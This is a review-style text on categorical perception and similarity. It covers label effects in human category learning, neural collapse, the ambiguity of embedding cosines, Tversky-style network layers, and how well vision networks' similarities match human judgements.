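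The single-dimension categories in these experiments tended to be either trivially easy or impossible to learn, so they could not be used to test the effect of learning. Difficulty seems to matter with richer items too. In *Warping Similarity Space in Category Learning by Human Subjects*, Pevtzow and Harnad used two easy and two hard tasks with visual textures, and only people who succeeded at the hard tasks showed categorical perception. If similarity changes only when the task requires it, then learning to name items does not always change how similar they seem.

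### Did perception change, or only the answer?

People who have spent an hour calling certain creatures Gexes may rate two of them as similar because they share that name. They may want to please the experimenter, or they may consider the shared name another similarity. In either case, their judgement would change without any change in how the creatures looked to them.

Livingston and colleagues reply that people who relied on names should also have rated Gexes and Zofs as less alike, which they did not reliably do. The small groups weaken this argument, and so does Tversky's contrast model, in which a name is another feature. Two Gexes gain a shared feature, while a Gex and a Zof gain one distinctive feature each. If shared features count for more than distinctive ones, names could produce compression with hardly any expansion.

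They also argue that names should affect all pairs in a category equally, whereas perceived similarity increased more for some pairs of chicks than for others. But they tested this by sorting the pairs into groups with small, medium and large changes, then checking whether the groups differed. Groups formed this way will differ even if all the variation is noise.

Chinese and English speakers sorted containers very similarly, which suggests that names alone have little effect on perceived similarity. But the speakers had not been trained on the names shortly before sorting, and nobody knows how they would have sorted the containers before they learned to talk.

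William James thought that names change perception. In 1890 he wrote that people learn to tell claret from burgundy because each taste comes to recall its own name, and the names differ more than the tastes do. In *Disentangling the effects of attentional weighting and associative mediation in perceptual learning*, George and Oltean (2019) tested this idea against the alternative that people learn which dimensions to attend to. Most earlier experiments could not separate the two explanations, because items that differed on the relevant dimension also tended to have different names.

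George and Oltean avoided the problem by using the Type II categories of Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, in which category membership depends on two dimensions together and a third is irrelevant. Their items were grey squares with a white bar across them, and they varied in the brightness of the square and the horizontal and vertical position of the bar. They first measured the smallest difference each person could detect and adjusted the items to match. After learning the categories, people saw two items for 150 milliseconds each, with a jumble of shapes in between, and said whether the two items were the same.

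| How the patterns differed | Category | Correctly judged different |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant dimension only | Same | 42.3% |
| One relevant dimension | Different | 61.3% |
| One relevant and the irrelevant dimension | Different | 72.8% |
| Both relevant dimensions | Same | 80.5% |

The last two rows matter most. People did better with patterns that differed on both relevant dimensions but had the same name than with patterns from different categories. If different names made patterns seem less similar, the reverse should have happened.

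The researchers converted the answers into d′, a measure of sensitivity that corrects for how readily each person says "different". Attention to the relevant dimensions raised d′ by 0.46, while a difference in category raised it by only 0.13, which was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the effect of category ran from −0.01 to 0.26, so this experiment does not rule out a small effect of names. George and Oltean ran two further experiments with other category structures, and they conclude from all three that attention changes perceptual similarity and names do not.

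Half of the 40 students in the first experiment failed to learn the categories, and the analysis excludes them. There was also no untrained group, so the result could come from stretching the relevant dimensions or from shrinking the irrelevant one. A quick same-different task gives people little time to think about category names, which may well have more influence on unhurried ratings like those of the Gexes and Zofs.

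A better check for ratings uses an unlabelled item. If learning has really made two fish look more alike, their rated similarities to a third, unlabelled fish should also become closer. In *Ties That Bind*, Livingston, Andrews and Dwyer applied this test, which Goldstone, Lippa and Shiffrin had devised, to pictures of two families of fish. The ratings involving the unlabelled fish changed in the same way as the others, which suggests that the compression was not just a response to labels. The study used only one such fish, so the test would be more convincing with several.

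The same experiment also compared the effects of names and resemblance. After people had learned the two categories, the researchers extended one category's name step by step to fish that looked more and more like the other category, much as "box" might be extended to a bottle-like juice pack. On the similarity map, these fish moved towards the category they resembled, not the one whose name they shared. But the mapping method allows groups to differ only in how much weight they give each dimension, so it could hardly have shown a single fish moving towards the category whose name it shared while nearby fish stayed in place.

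*Effects of categorization on color perception* (1995) used colour matching instead of ratings. People adjusted a colour to match an object that stayed on the screen. They made the match redder if the object's shape belonged to a category of mostly red things, even though the shape was irrelevant to the task. Nobody needed to remember the colour, so a remembered label is an unlikely explanation, but people might still have deliberately shifted the match in the direction they expected.

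Distracting people from using words is a more direct test. George and Oltean describe a study by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues in which Russian speakers were better than English speakers at quickly telling apart blues that have different names in Russian. The advantage disappeared when people also did a verbal task, but not when they also did a spatial one. Here, names seem to help during the comparison without permanently changing how the blues look.

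Names cannot fully explain this effect, because rats show something similar. In experiments around 1950, Douglas Lawrence rewarded rats for choosing by brightness. They then learned a new problem faster if it also depended on brightness. This shows that what the rats attended to had changed, though not necessarily how similar black and white looked to them.

Van Geert and Wagemans propose in *What good is goodness?* that people may compare shapes with reference points, which are particular examples that serve as standards. These comparisons, rather than the category boundary itself, could make some equal differences look larger than others. To distinguish this explanation from a stretched perceptual space, researchers would have to move the reference points while keeping the boundary in place.

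### Why networks stretch distances near a boundary

Researchers can compute the distances between a network's internal states before and after it learns categories, without the risk that it changes its answers to please an experimenter. In the 1990s Harnad and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce lines of different lengths and then to sort them into short and long, or short, medium and long. Learning to sort produced strong compression within categories and expansion between them in the middle layer, even though people find such one-dimensional categories hard to learn. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, say it is still unclear whether categorical perception is essential to categorizing or only a by-product.

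*Categorical Perception* (2020) gives a reason to expect that learning categories changes perceived similarity. A network that only has to name an item's category gains little from representing the item precisely when it lies far from a boundary, because a small error can change the answer only near a boundary.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, turn this into a mathematical result. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. They show that reducing this penalty requires the last layer before the decision to carry as much information as possible about the category. If the items vary along one feature x, and the layer has many units and little noise, that information is approximately

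I(category; activity) = I(category; x) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] p(x) dx

Here p(x) is how common each value of x is. F_cat(x), the category information, measures how quickly the class probabilities change as x changes. F_code(x) measures how quickly the network's activity changes, relative to its noise. The integral is the information that the network loses to noise. The network loses the most information where the class probabilities change fast but its activity changes slowly, so the best network is most sensitive where F_cat is large, near a category boundary.

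The case of two classes shows how big the effect can be. Suppose the probability of the first class is P(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−kx)), so the boundary is at x = 0 and a larger k makes the change more abrupt. The definition of category information is

F_cat(x) = P′²/P + P′²/(1 − P) = P′²/[P(1 − P)]

where P′ is the slope of P. For this curve the slope is kP(1 − P), which gives F_cat(x) = k²P(1 − P). If k is 4, the category information is 16 × 0.25 = 4 at the boundary. At x = 1, P is about 0.982 and the category information is only about 0.28.

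The network's distance between two very similar items is proportional to the square root of F_code. If F_code matches F_cat, this distance is 2 per unit of x at the boundary and about 0.53 per unit at x = 1. Adding up these small distances gives 1.73 between items at −0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.61 between items at 0.5 and 1.5, even though both pairs are equally far apart in x. This is the categorical perception that Liberman's listeners showed.

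Matching F_code exactly to F_cat is optimal only under one kind of limit on what the network can represent. If the network instead had a fixed average sensitivity to spread over the items, the best F_code would be proportional to the square root of F_cat, and local distances would be only about 1.9 times larger at the boundary than at x = 1. The prediction that distances stretch near the boundary is therefore firmer than any prediction of how much they stretch.

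Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the prediction on handwritten digits. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units to recognise all ten digits, and made a series of 31 images that changed gradually from a 4 to a 9. After training, the last hidden layer was most sensitive where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. The cosine distance between neighbouring images, which is much easier to compute, followed almost the same curve. A deeper network gave similar results, as had their earlier tests with other architectures and with pictures of cats and dogs. In those earlier tests, the stretching increased gradually from layer to layer.

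The largest stretch need not be exactly at the boundary. If one category varies more than the other, the peak of the category information shifts towards the more variable one. The shift is usually small, but it can be large when one category varies far more, as pizzas do compared with quarters. Researchers who test people only on the pair that straddles the boundary could therefore miss the effect's peak.

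The theory does not settle the dispute about labels in people, because the network is trained to produce the right label and the layer that stretches most feeds directly into the labels. According to the theory, such stretching helps with categorizing, so it would not be surprising if people's perception changed in the same way. The theory also assumes that some items are truly ambiguous and that the network has learned the full range of items rather than a limited sample. With long training on a limited set, compression can go much further, until the members of a class nearly coincide with their average.

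These digit classifiers are far smaller than the models that companies released in 2025 and 2026. Large language models also learn by minimising cross-entropy, but their classes are the possible next tokens. If the same reasoning applies to them, their internal distances should stretch where the likely next token changes, which is not necessarily at the boundary between bottles and jugs.

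## Similarity and class boundaries inside a trained classifier

A network's distances can stretch near a class boundary even if the network never uses those distances to choose a class. Most classifiers make the choice in a separate last step. The earlier layers turn an image into an embedding h, and a linear classifier then gives each class k the score

wₖ·h + bₖ

Here wₖ is a list of weights for the class and bₖ is a constant, the bias. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. The network picks the class with the highest score, so the boundary between two classes is the flat surface where their scores are equal. This step does not compare items with one another. Researchers do that afterwards, usually by computing the Euclidean distance or cosine similarity between two embeddings.

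### Dot products, cosines and distances

Suppose an item has the embedding x = (1, 1.2), class A has the weights (3, 0), class B has the weights (0, 1), and there are no biases. The dot products are 3 for A and 1.2 for B, so the network classifies x as A. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives about 0.64 for A and 0.77 for B, so x is more similar to B by this measure. The item is also closer to B in Euclidean distance (about 1.0, compared with 2.3 for A).

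The scores favour A only because A's weight vector is three times as long as B's. The classifier's boundary is the line where the second coordinate is three times the first, while an item is equally similar to A and B by cosine when its two coordinates are equal. The classifier therefore assigns any item with positive coordinates between those two lines to A, even though the item has a higher cosine similarity to B.

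The length of an item's vector scales all its dot products equally, so without biases the ranking of the classes depends on the length of each class's weight vector times its cosine with the item. If all the classes have weight vectors of the same length and the same bias, the highest score, the highest cosine and the smallest Euclidean distance belong to the same class for every item.

Neither the dot product nor the usual cosine distance (one minus the cosine) is a metric. The dot product of (0, 1) with itself is 1, but with (0, 5) it is 5, so an item can have a higher similarity to something else than to itself. Cosine distance breaks the triangle inequality. For directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, each neighbouring pair is 0.29 apart, but the outer pair is 1 apart. The problem with cosine distance is fairly minor, because the angle itself obeys the triangle inequality and puts pairs in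 the same order.

### When the boundary follows the nearest mean

A class's weights are not an item, so it is more natural to measure distance from the class mean cₖ, the average embedding of its members. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, show how this relates to a linear classifier. The squared Euclidean distance from an item to a class mean is

|h − cₖ|² = h·h − 2cₖ·h + cₖ·cₖ

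The term h·h is the same for every class, so the nearest mean belongs to the class with the largest 2cₖ·h − cₖ·cₖ. This rule is a linear classifier with weights wₖ = 2cₖ and biases bₖ = −cₖ·cₖ.

Other weights can produce the same boundary, because multiplying every class's score by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each score, doesn't change any decision. With two classes, the linear boundary is the same as the nearest-mean boundary if and only if the difference between the two sets of weights points in the same direction as the difference between the two means, and the biases place the boundary halfway between the means.

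If (3, 0) and (0, 1) are the class means, the nearest-mean rule has weights (6, 0) and (0, 2) and biases −9 and −1. The item x then scores −3 for A and 1.4 for B, so the rule now assigns it to B. The weights still point in the same directions, but the biases cancel the advantage of A's longer weight vector.

A linear classifier doesn't have to meet these conditions. Each of its class regions is still convex, as Gärdenfors's theory predicts for concepts, because it is the intersection of half-spaces, one for every other class. But the regions need not be Voronoi cells around the class means, and a boundary can run much closer to one mean than to the other.

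### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that ordinary training often brings these conditions about. They trained 480 image classifiers, using three network designs and seven sets of images, and kept going after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the networks can become more confident. As it fell, the last-layer embeddings approached a simple arrangement:

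1. Images of the same class moved towards their class mean, so the variation within classes became tiny compared with the variation between them.
2. Measured from the overall mean, the class means became equally long, with the same angle between every pair.
3. Each class's weights became proportional to its mean.
4. The classifier's choice became the class with the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and about −0.11 for ten. Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the others for the classifiers produced by two standard training losses. When all the class means have the same length, the term cₖ·cₖ is the same for every class and doesn't affect which class is nearest. Dot product, cosine and distance then pick the same class, provided that all vectors are measured from the overall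 mean.

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that any set of C vectors has an average cosine of −1/(C − 1) between pairs if the vectors are equally long after their mean is subtracted, whatever the network has learned. This average alone is therefore not evidence of collapse. Papyan and colleagues have stronger evidence because they also measured how much the cosines varied from pair to pair, and the variation shrank towards zero.

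Full collapse would make a network's metric agree perfectly with its class boundaries, but the metric would contain no information beyond class membership. A truck would be as far from a car as from a frog. Distances would have only two values, one within a class and one between classes, much like the useless metric that Tversky described.

Collapse also depends on how the network is trained. It usually requires near-perfect accuracy on the training images. According to *Unpacking Softmax* (2025), heavy random alteration of those images often prevents a network from reaching that accuracy, and classes with too few examples can merge into a single point. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the algorithm that adjusts the weights also affects collapse.

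### New images and longer training

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested whether neural collapse extends to new images. They trained several network designs on five image datasets until the training error was zero. Variation within classes became very small for many of the training sets but never became negligible for test images. Training on more images reduced this test variation but did not eliminate it.

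Papyan and colleagues found that disagreement between the classifier and the nearest-mean rule on test images tended towards zero as training went on. The boundary can follow distance on new images even when their embeddings keep plenty of variation, because an image can lie well away from its class mean and still be closer to it than to any other mean.

Collapse can also remove distinctions needed for a later task. Hui and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from vehicles, then retrained it to recognise eight kinds, such as cat, frog, ship and truck. The more the embeddings of the training images had collapsed in the first task, the less accurate the network was on the second. This makes sense because if every animal had the same embedding, no classifier could use it to tell a cat from a frog. They also point out that networks with identical boundaries can differ in whether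 their embeddings collapse, so a boundary does not determine the distances inside a class.

Even the distances between classes can change while the labels stay the same. In *Structure Before Collapse* (2026), Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained networks on toy languages. One of these had 800 inputs and eight labels, such as "red circle" and "red square". The labels were given to the network in a form that didn't show that these two classes shared a colour. Early in training, classes that shared a colour or shape were still closer together than those that didn't. After thousands more passes through the data, this pattern weakened and the classes moved towards equal separation. Both changes were stronger in larger networks. How much graded similarity a researcher finds between the classes therefore depends on when they measure the distances, and late in training they might find almost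 none.

### Language models do not fully collapse

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, explain why we should not expect full collapse in language models, where each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is a class. Some tokens are far more common than others, similar contexts can have different continuations, and training usually makes at most a few passes through the text. There are also too many tokens for the equal-angle arrangement, which is possible only if the number of classes is at most one more than the number of dimensions. Their models had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 dimensions.

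Among models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, larger models had less variation within each class and more often chose the class with the nearest mean. But the classes' weights did not align with their means, so only part of the pattern appeared.

Abrahao measured 14 existing models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. In 13 of them, differences between contexts with the same next token accounted for 79–91% of the variance in the embeddings. The figure was 69% in the other model, whose class means lay nearly along one line. This share did not shrink consistently as models got larger, and Abrahao argues that the variation is stored information about the context, not incomplete collapse.

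Part of the argument is a proof that if the right choice between two words depends on the context, the embeddings must vary by at least a minimum amount. This minimum grows with the information the context gives about the choice. All 286 word pairs that Abrahao tested satisfied the bound, but the variation that separated the two words was typically 21 times the minimum, so the proof leaves most of it unexplained.

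### Classifiers built on distance

Designers can make class boundaries follow a metric by using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each item the class of the closest stored example. Its boundaries can take almost any shape, but it has to store and search the examples, and one mislabelled example can cause it to misclassify nearby items.

Prototypical networks, which Snell and colleagues introduced, store one point per class. The network embeds a few labelled examples, takes their mean as the prototype, and gives a new item the class probabilities

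P(k) = exp(−|h − cₖ|²) / Σ exp(−|h − cⱼ|²)

with the sum running over all classes j. This is the generalized context model with Gaussian similarity and a single remembered item in each category. An earlier design, matching networks, weighs the labelled examples individually by their similarity to the new item, which makes it more like an ordinary exemplar model. With one example per class and the same distance measure, the two designs are equivalent.

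Snell and colleagues tested whether a network could sort images into five classes it had not trained on, after seeing one or five examples of each.

| Method | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, using an ordinary classifier's embeddings | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Matching networks | 43.4% | 51.1% |
| Prototypical networks | 49.4% | 68.2% |

Part of this advantage comes from two changes other than the prototypes. The prototypical networks used Euclidean distance instead of cosine and were trained on more classes at a time, and Snell and colleagues found that both changes raised accuracy. They suspect that Euclidean distance suits prototypes because the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples.

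The main advantage of prototypical networks is that a new class needs only a few labelled examples and no retraining. But without separately trained weights and biases for each class, a highly variable class, such as pizzas, can't get a wider region than a uniform one, such as quarters, unless the embedding provides it. Prototypical networks still need labels to train on, and *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that they are hard to use outside supervised learning.

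Agreement between distance and class is also weak evidence for a shared metric in these systems, because training fits the metric to the categories by moving the embeddings until the nearest prototype is usually the right one. The fixed-metric view of human categories is the stronger claim that similarities measured separately would predict the categories.

### Same decisions, different cosines

The cosines between embeddings can be arbitrary even when a model's predictions are not. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this for a simple kind of recommender system. The system takes a table X showing which users chose which items and finds two smaller matrices, A and B, such that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of XA are the users' embeddings and the rows of B are the items' embeddings. The dot product of a user's embedding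 and an item's embedding predicts whether the user will choose that item.

One common training objective penalises large values only in the product ABᵀ. Let D be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, so that it stretches or shrinks each dimension separately. If AD replaces A and BD⁻¹ replaces B, the product is

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Rescaling leaves the predictions and the penalty unchanged, so training does not favor one scaling over another. But it changes the cosines between items, as in this invented example with one user and two items.

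| First dimension of the items | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | User's scores | Cosine between the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Tripled | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Divided by three | (6, 1) | (1/3, 1) | (1/3, −1) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Steck and colleagues call this result "bizarre", since each item is then similar only to itself. Another common objective penalises the user and item embeddings separately, which fixes the scaling and makes the cosines unique. Whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity remains an open question.

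The same algebra applies to a linear classifier. In the example with x, A and B, tripling the first dimension of every embedding and dividing the first weight of every class by three gives x = (3, 1.2), A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The scores are still 3 and 1.2, but the cosines are now 0.93 for A and 0.37 for B, so A has both the higher score and the higher cosine. Rescaling can therefore change whether the most similar class is the predicted one, without changing any prediction. In the generalized context model, stretching a dimension does move the boundary, because there are no class weights to shrink in compensation.

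*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument from stretching to every invertible linear transformation of the embeddings. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) describes a broad family of models, including language models and several types of classifier, in which different embeddings can produce the same probabilities.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Steck and colleagues proved their result only for linear models, though they expect similar problems in deep networks. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the freedom to stretch dimensions disappears if training keeps every embedding at length 1, because stretching would generally change those lengths. Cosine distance is then half the squared Euclidean distance, so both measures rank neighbours identically. This is a good answer for models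 trained that way, and Steck and colleagues themselves suggest training with cosine as a remedy. For language models, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) notes that the standard training objective does not determine the geometry, but that gradient descent, the usual training method, often produces a roughly Euclidean one anyway. Cosines in such a model may well be meaningful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

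### Replacing the dot product with features

A classifier's similarity measure doesn't have to be geometric. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) replaced the dot product with a learnable version of Tversky's contrast model. In Tversky's original model, an object either has a feature or lacks it, which was an obstacle because networks learn by making small adjustments to continuous numbers.

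The layer represents each feature as a vector too. An object has a feature if its dot product with the feature's vector is positive, and a larger dot product means it has more of the feature. In one version, the layer multiplies the object's amount of each shared feature by the class prototype's amount and adds up the results. It then subtracts α times the total for features that only the object has and β times the total for those that only the prototype has. Training adjusts the features, the prototypes and the weights α and β.

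Suppose two features measure the two coordinates. An item at (2, −1) has 2 units of the first feature and lacks the second, and a prototype at (1, 3) has 1 unit of the first and 3 of the second. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the item to the prototype is 2 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, and the similarity of the prototype to the item is 2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4. The ordinary dot product is −1 in both directions.

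One such layer can also separate categories that a single linear layer cannot. For example, it can pick out the cases where exactly one of two inputs is on, which is the logic of the Type II categories that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins used. Training the new layer sometimes failed, depending on its starting values.

The final version of *Tversky Neural Networks*, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, reports better results on ordinary tasks too. An image network trained from scratch to identify bird species became 2.36 percentage points more accurate. GPT-2, a small language model, had 34.8% fewer parameters, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, fell by 7.8%.

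The benefit varied a lot with how the networks were trained. In the 2025 version, Doumbouya and colleagues also started from an image network already trained on other pictures. When they trained only its last layer on the birds, the new layer scored 44.9% against 36.0% for the standard one, though it also had more parameters. When they retrained the whole network, the scores were 83.7% and 83.6%. When they started from the released GPT-2 and used its token embeddings as prototypes, perplexity was slightly worse, at 20.5 against 20.0. The improvement they found when training GPT-2 from scratch on the same small collection of text was between two weak models, both with perplexities above 100.

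The trained networks gave more weight to the item's distinctive features than to the prototype's. This matches Tversky's claim that people focus on the subject of a comparison. But the networks learned to name images and predict words, and the tests compared accuracy and perplexity, not agreement with people's similarity ratings. The asymmetry could help classification for reasons unrelated to how people compare things.

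### What the mathematics can settle

Anyone with access to a network can check exactly where its classes follow a chosen distance and where they don't. The answer depends on the training objective, when training stopped, and how the last step turns embeddings into classes, but not on what people find similar. Two networks can give every image the same class probabilities even though ranking pairs of images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings gives a different order in each network. At most one of those rankings can match people's exactly, and finding out which is closer requires similarity judgements from people because the class decisions are the same.

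## Vision networks compared with human judgements

A typical image classifier learns only from class labels. The labels don't specify that a cat is more like a dog than like a ship, although learning to recognise all three may still place cats nearer to dogs. If the classifier's distances match people's similarity judgements, one representation could support both similarity and class boundaries. If the distances need adjusting first, the adjustment shows how they differ from the judgements.

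### Reweighting a classifier's features

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, made an early and broad comparison. They collected 120 photographs in each of six sets: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixture. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within a set from 0 to 10, giving 428,400 ratings, some of which Marjieh and colleagues later reused. The researchers ran the photographs through networks that had learned to recognise 1,000 classes of object. They then predicted the similarity of images i and j from the last layer before the class scores:

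s(i, j) = Σ wₖ fₖ(i) fₖ(j)

Here fₖ(i) is the activity of unit k for image i, and wₖ is its weight. If every weight is 1, the formula is the ordinary dot product. Weights fitted to people's ratings play the same role as attention weights in an exemplar model. The table gives the proportion of variance in the ratings that the best network explained, and how consistent the ratings were.

| Images | Reliability of ratings | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new images | Fitted weights, new pairs |
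|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixture | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

With equal weights, the network matched people's similarity ratings fairly well for animals and poorly for furniture. Its main weakness was that it lacked broad groups. A map of people's ratings showed distinct clusters of animals, but a map of the network's similarities did not. One likely reason is that 120 of the 1,000 training classes were dog breeds, so the network was rewarded for telling breeds apart but not for treating them all as dogs. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks predicted similarity judgements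 better than models based on features, but no better than models based on categories. People's similarity judgements therefore seem to contain category information that these classifiers lacked.

Fitting the weights raised explained variance, averaged over the six sets, from 0.37 to 0.68 for new pairs of images used in the fitting, but only to 0.49 for images left out of it. With thousands of weights and 7,140 pairs per set, some of the fit was probably specific to the photographs used.

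The weights also transferred badly between sets. Weights fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variance for animals, compared with 58% when all weights were equal. Peterson and colleagues suggest that this is because ratings of fruit provide no information about units that respond mainly to animals, which is a simpler explanation than people attending to different features when they compare animals and fruits. They report much better transfer (53–63%) when they fitted the weights to five sets and tested them on the sixth. Some of these figures look too high. For fruits, the transferred weights explained 63% of the variance, more than the 53% explained by weights fitted to fruits themselves.

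### Comparisons with an anchor

The classifier's last step can undo any rotation of the embedding, so training gives individual units no special status. Reweighting the units one at a time, however, assumes that each is meaningful on its own. In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) therefore tried transforms that mix the units.

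Their data came from people who looked at photographs of 16 bird species. Each time, they saw one bird and chose the most similar of two others, or the two most similar of eight. These choices gave 112,784 comparisons of the form "this bird is more like the first than the second". The unchanged embedding correctly predicted 67.8% of held-out comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Peterson and colleagues' method reached 78.0%, and the best linear transform reached 90.3%. Accuracy was lower for new photographs, but the methods ranked in the same order.

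The best transform did not treat the two birds in a comparison alike. It calculated the similarity of a query bird q to another bird r as

s(q, r) = qᵀWr

where W is a table of weights, one for each pairing of a feature of q with a feature of r. In an invented example with two features, W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), bird A is (1, 0) and bird B is (0, 1). The similarity of A to B is then 1, but the similarity of B to A is 0. The query works as an anchor, much like the subject of a comparison in Tversky's account, and no metric can reproduce this.

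Attarian and colleagues found that allowing this asymmetry improved the predictions, and they take it as support for Tversky. But the asymmetric version also dropped the symmetric version's requirement that W have the form VᵀV, which means that a shared feature can never make two birds less similar. Testing a symmetric table that allowed negative contributions would show how much of the gain came from the anchor.

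### Do the same weights predict categories?

Network features can also predict how people categorize. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, collected the CIFAR-10H dataset, in which 2,570 people sorted 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, giving about 50 answers per photograph. People agreed on most photographs but sometimes split between cat and dog, deer and horse, or automobile and truck, and these divided answers are the most useful for studying category boundaries.

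The researchers put features from several sources into prototype and exemplar models, with distances of the form

d(y, z) = Σ (yₘ − zₘ)²/σₘ²

where a smaller σₘ gives dimension m more weight. One version of the prototype model had separate weights for each category, so that a varied category could extend further than a uniform one.

The choice of features mattered far more than the choice between prototypes and exemplars. Features from networks trained to classify these ten categories predicted people's answers well, while raw pixels and features from a network trained without labels did poorly. The best models also predicted people's answers better than the classifier's class probabilities did, mainly for ambiguous images. The best prototype model predicted people's second most common answer about 3 percentage points more often than the classifier did.

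Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, unlike in most laboratory studies. Battleday and colleagues warn that their classifiers had learned to separate these categories with linear boundaries, which favours prototype models. However, the two kinds of model also performed similarly with raw pixels. In simulations, exemplar models did better on complex categories with few dimensions, but lost this advantage with many dimensions if there were enough examples. Exemplar models may therefore have done better in laboratory studies partly because those studies used simple stimuli such as semicircles and squares.

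The weights in these models have the same form as those that Peterson and colleagues fitted to similarity ratings, but their values may differ. The two sets of weights were fitted to different kinds of data, similarity ratings and category answers, using different photographs and mostly different networks. A direct test would fit weights to similarity judgements, hold them fixed, and measure how much worse they predict the names people give the same images than weights fitted to those names do. Battleday and colleagues left a related comparison, using maps built from similarity judgements, to future work.

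Peterson and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to this test. They applied the weights from the ratings to new photographs and clustered them into two, three or four categories, then made other categories from the unweighted similarities. People learned one set of categories by trial and error, and were more accurate with those from the weighted similarities. The advantage varied between image sets, but the result is good evidence that weights fitted only to similarity can help predict category learning.

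The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary categories. Clustering groups similar items together, so the experiment shows that people easily learn categories that follow their sense of similarity, but not that bottles and jugs are such categories. Clustering the shapes from Liège by people's similarity ratings would have put them in the wrong groups, because their legs determined the category and their tops determined similarity.

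### Accuracy without agreement

If good class boundaries required human-like similarity, better classifiers should agree more closely with people's similarity judgements. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested this with 1.46 million odd-one-out choices that people made about photographs from THINGS, a collection covering 1,854 kinds of object. For each triplet of images, they found the two with the highest cosine similarity in a network and counted the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time. People disagree about some triplets, so even a perfect model could match only about 67%.

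A network's accuracy on ImageNet, the usual test of image classification, correlated only weakly (0.099) with its agreement with human judgements. Network size and design made little difference. The training objective and images mattered more, and networks trained on captioned images or on larger and more varied collections agreed better with people.

The better classifiers scored higher on a control task in which the odd one out was the image from a different broad category, so they had learned more about categories in general. But they agreed with people no more often than weaker classifiers did on triplets such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, which all belong to different categories and have no obvious odd one out.

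Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, found that a more accurate image classifier predicted people's similarity judgements less well than an older one. People saw an image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The dataset has 384,277 such trials and covers all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The older network, VGG16, predicted 74.4% of the comparisons implied by people's choices when similarity was measured by cosine, while the more accurate Inception-ResNetV2 predicted 65.2%. An embedding fitted to people's choices reached 80.7%, but Roads and Love tested it on the same data they had used to fit it.

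The choice of distance mattered as much as the choice of network. With Euclidean distance instead of cosine, VGG16's score fell from 74.4% to 63.1%. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher compared the embeddings in the wrong way, and that they hold more information about human similarity judgements than the score indicates.

### Changing one and measuring the other

Correlations across networks cannot show how changing the similarities would affect the categories. In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) changed the similarities and the categories in turn. Following Gärdenfors's theory, they measured how close to convex the regions were for 27 broad categories from THINGS.

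To measure convexity, they linked every image to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest path through these links between two members of a category, and calculated the percentage of images on the path that belonged to that category. A path of five images with one from another category would score 80%. The convexity score is the average over all pairs.

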